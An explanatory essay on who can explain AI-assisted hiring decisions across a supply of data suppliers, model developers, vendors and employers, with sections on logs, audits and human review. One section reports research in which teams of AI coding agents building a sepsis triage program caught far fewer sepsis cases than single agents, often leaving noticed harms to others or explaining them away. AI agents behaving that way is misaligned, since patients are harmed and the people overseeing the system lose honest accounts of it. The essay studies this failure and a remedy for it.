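| Data supplier | Where the past applications came from | Which files it sold | No, it has no data about her |
| Model developer | What the ranking model learned to predict | Versions of the model | Probably not, since it has no dealings with her |
| Software vendor | How the software combines the two models | Changes to its product | Perhaps, if its ranking largely settles the outcome |
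| Employer | How it set up the software for this job | What went into the software and what came out | Yes |
| Recruiter | Whose summaries she read | Whom she invited | Her employer answers for her |

The last column follows European law, which puts the duty mainly on the employer. The vendor could share that duty if it is itself responsible for the processing and its customer relies heavily on the result, as with the German credit agency SCHUFA.

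In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) represent a supply chain as a graph, with an arrow from each component to the ones that use it. They point out that organisations normally know their direct suppliers but not all the suppliers further back. One of their examples is a hiring tool that begins with software for reading scanned documents. If that software misread the end date of Leila's last job as 2020 instead of 2023, the ranking model would receive a career gap three years too long. An explanation could then correctly show that the gap had lowered her score, and the employer would have no reason to doubt it.

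### Why the employer may be unable to answer

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence. Companies that connect their systems to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but these logs often omit the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it looked up, the thresholds, and any processing after the model finished.

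Suppose Leila complains in October about a rejection in April. The employer runs her application again and gets a different score. The provider may have updated the model, the vendor may have changed a setting, or somebody may have edited the job description. Without records of these changes, the employer can explain the October score but not the April score used to reject her. Jankov and Piernot give no figures for how often this happens.

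The employer could ask for such records in its contract with the vendor. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI in English law. But a clause making the vendor pay for mistakes does not by itself oblige it to hand over logs, which the parties may need to establish who made the mistake. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that identifying who influenced an output can be much harder than in ordinary software disputes.

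Small customers may also have little power to negotiate. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised British law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) for leaving large developers too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee wants the companies best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), it proposed requiring everyone in the chain of a high-risk system to investigate the risks, with duties that depend on their role. Deployers of systems with significant effects would have to disclose that they use AI and explain fully what they use it for.

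Assigning duties to each role makes more sense than moving all responsibility to developers, because employers also make choices that developers cannot see. But the proposals are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Three true explanations that omit the reason

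Even if every participant kept good records and answered honestly, Leila might not learn why she was left out. Suppose 200 people apply. The ranking model scores each out of 100 and deducts 3 points for a year's gap in employment. Leila scores 81 and comes twelfth, while the person in tenth place scores 83. Her summary correctly records that she spent the missing year on parental leave. The recruiter never holds parental leave against anyone, but she reads only the top ten summaries and invites three of those applicants.

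Leila asks everyone for an explanation. The developer says that the gap lowered her score by 3 points and that 81 is a strong score, not a rejection. The vendor shows her the summary, which mentions her leave. The recruiter says that she herself ignores parental leave and chose the three best candidates she read about. All of this is true, but the deduction kept Leila off the list, so the recruiter, the only person who would have disregarded the gap, never saw her name.

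Without the deduction, Leila would have had 84 points, enough for a place in the top ten if nobody else near the top had a gap. So we can work out what would have happened under other settings.

| Would the recruiter have read about Leila? | Ten summaries | Twenty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| With the deduction | no | yes |
| Without the deduction | yes | yes |

Changing either the deduction or the length of the list alone would have led to a different outcome, so each change gives a correct counterfactual explanation of the whole process. But the developer does not know that the recruiter stops at ten, and the employer may not know about the deduction.

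A similar problem can arise inside a single model. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) describes a hypothetical medical model in which one part computes a risk factor from age and another from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the factors or multiplies them. If the factors are 2 and 3, the result is 5 with addition and 6 with multiplication, a difference that hardly matters. But if treatment reduces the blood pressure factor from 3 to 0, the result falls to 2 with addition and to 0 with multiplication.

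*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* shows that explanations of a system's components together recover the behaviour of the whole if they reproduce how each component works and the reader knows how the components connect. Leila received only a few facts about how each step worked, and nobody told her how the steps connected. Some components also cannot be separated afterwards. When a company trains an existing model further on its own data, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell what each ingredient contributed.

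They also found, in theory and in experiments, that explanations become less faithful as a supply chain gets longer and wider. As a rough illustration, if three companies each explain their own step, each explanation is right in 90% of cases, and the errors are independent, all three are right in only about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

One remedy is to test the whole process together, as in the table of Leila's chances, which statisticians call a factorial experiment. *CAFE* (2026) offers software that runs these experiments on applications built from several AI components. It estimates how much each component affects the results and how the components affect one another, repeating runs to separate real effects from chance. However, it is meant to help developers choose a good configuration, so an average effect from it would not explain what happened to one applicant. Somebody must also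 be able to run every component. Ten components with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, although some designs need only a fraction of them.

### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task by using tools, for example to run programs or send messages. Developers increasingly combine agents into teams. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for a technology law journal at Berkeley, describes systems in which a main agent divides a request among specialised agents, often from different companies. She argues that the liability rules now under discussion assume a single agent.

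A team of AI agents can also behave differently from its members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams could get more done than individual agents but stray further from the behaviour their developer had trained into each agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why.

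In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible. Treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

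In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The researchers tried five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

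Capability did not consistently predict the gap. In another task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to weigh views against misinformation. This time, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. They had another language model read every agent's transcript and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Agents that saw a problem outside their own part of the work often left it to others or explained it away.

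Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points. This supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

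Letting agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams with every model back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind. A similar arrangement improved business proposals that teams wrote with Opus 4.1. The study covered only Claude models, so teams built from other companies' models may respond differently.

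A coding agent in the sepsis experiment could have truthfully reported that its part met the manager's instructions, but eight such reports would not have explained why the program missed patients. Srinivasan and colleagues could look for the reason because they had every transcript and could repeat each arrangement many times. A hospital using agents from several companies might have neither the full transcripts nor the ability to repeat the runs.

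Splitting the explanation among several agents may not help either. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared explanations from a single language model with those from a four-step team of agents, which included a guideline consultant and a final writer. The team's explanations referred more explicitly to medical criteria but overlapped less with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the model that made the predictions. On average, only 7.7% of the features in either the team's explanation or SHAP's top ranking appeared in both. The comparison covered just 14 patients, and SHAP's rankings depend on its settings.

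### Logs and documentation

To reconstruct what happened to Leila, an investigator would need the versions of both models, the instructions to the summarising model, her score and rank, the length of the list, and the names the recruiter read. An event log can record all of this as it happens. The investigator could then see that Leila came twelfth and that the recruiter read only ten names. To find out whether she would have been among those ten without the deduction, the investigator would still have to run the ranking model again, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn that version.

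Such a log would also hold private details, such as Leila's parental leave, about 200 people, most of whom were never interviewed. Keeping it for years would help with late complaints but make a leak more harmful. The employer could reduce the risk by deleting personal details once the time for complaints has passed and keeping only the settings and versions permanently.

Documentation describes a component in general, including where the data came from, what the model predicts and where it performs badly. It can reveal problems that a log of a single decision would not show. Suppose the vendor tests the ranking model on applications it bought from a data broker, without knowing that the developer had trained the model on the same applications. The model would do well on the test partly because its training data included the answers. With proper documentation from both suppliers, the vendor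 could notice the overlap. But documents go out of date when a supplier changes its product, and a customer who learns of a fault upstream may be unable to correct it.

### Outside audits

Unlike an applicant, an auditor can examine many decisions at once, but the result depends on how the auditor groups them. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. These invented figures show one way that can happen.

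| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Warehouse worker | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

An auditor who looked only at the totals would find no difference, although the tool steers white applicants towards one job and Black applicants towards the other. An audit of the vendor's product that stopped at the ranking would also miss Leila's problem, because the employer decides how many summaries the recruiter reads. Auditing each employer separately would catch more but cost more, and a small employer may hire too few people to give clear results.

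### Recording what people did

Employers often rely on the recruiter as a safeguard. The Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the idea that the "mere presence" of a person is enough, and wanted reviewers to be informed and independent. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that reviewers need the authority and time to act on their judgement. He cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies requiring human oversight. Green concluded that such policies often assume people can do things that, according to the evidence, they cannot do reliably.

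In November 2026, Colorado adopted rules for a law that takes effect in January 2027. Under these rules, if an employer looks at an AI score or ranking before or while making a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score or ranking influenced the decision. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an employer needs evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time she had and whether she was free to disagree to rebut this presumption. The presumption applies more clearly to the ten people whose rankings the recruiter saw than to Leila. Still, the employer could hardly claim that the ranking had no influence, since it determined whose summaries anyone read.

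Records of what people did can also help the next person who uses the system. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes "social transparency", which adds a note to an AI recommendation recording who did what with it, when and why. In the paper's example, a salesman named Aziz gets a recommended price from an AI tool, along with the main features behind it. He offers that price, and the client walks out. He would have learned from the notes that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendations, and that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

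Ehsan and Riedl report that, in a study of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and health care, such notes helped participants judge how far to trust a system and gave them useful information for challenging it. The method works even if the model is a black box. But the notes might also lead people to copy a mistaken majority, and staff may not want managers to see every time they overruled the software.

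Leila's entry would be empty because nobody acted on her application, but notes about other applicants could still help her. If recruiters kept writing that they had ignored a gap because it was for parental leave, somebody at the firm might ask why the ranking model deducted points for such gaps.

Written records can explain decisions only if people record their real reasons. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, observes that everyday work only partly follows the rules that managers issue. A recruiter who has to enter a reason 50 times a day may soon write "not the best match" every time. The firm would then have a complete file to show a regulator, but the file wouldn't explain why she chose anyone.
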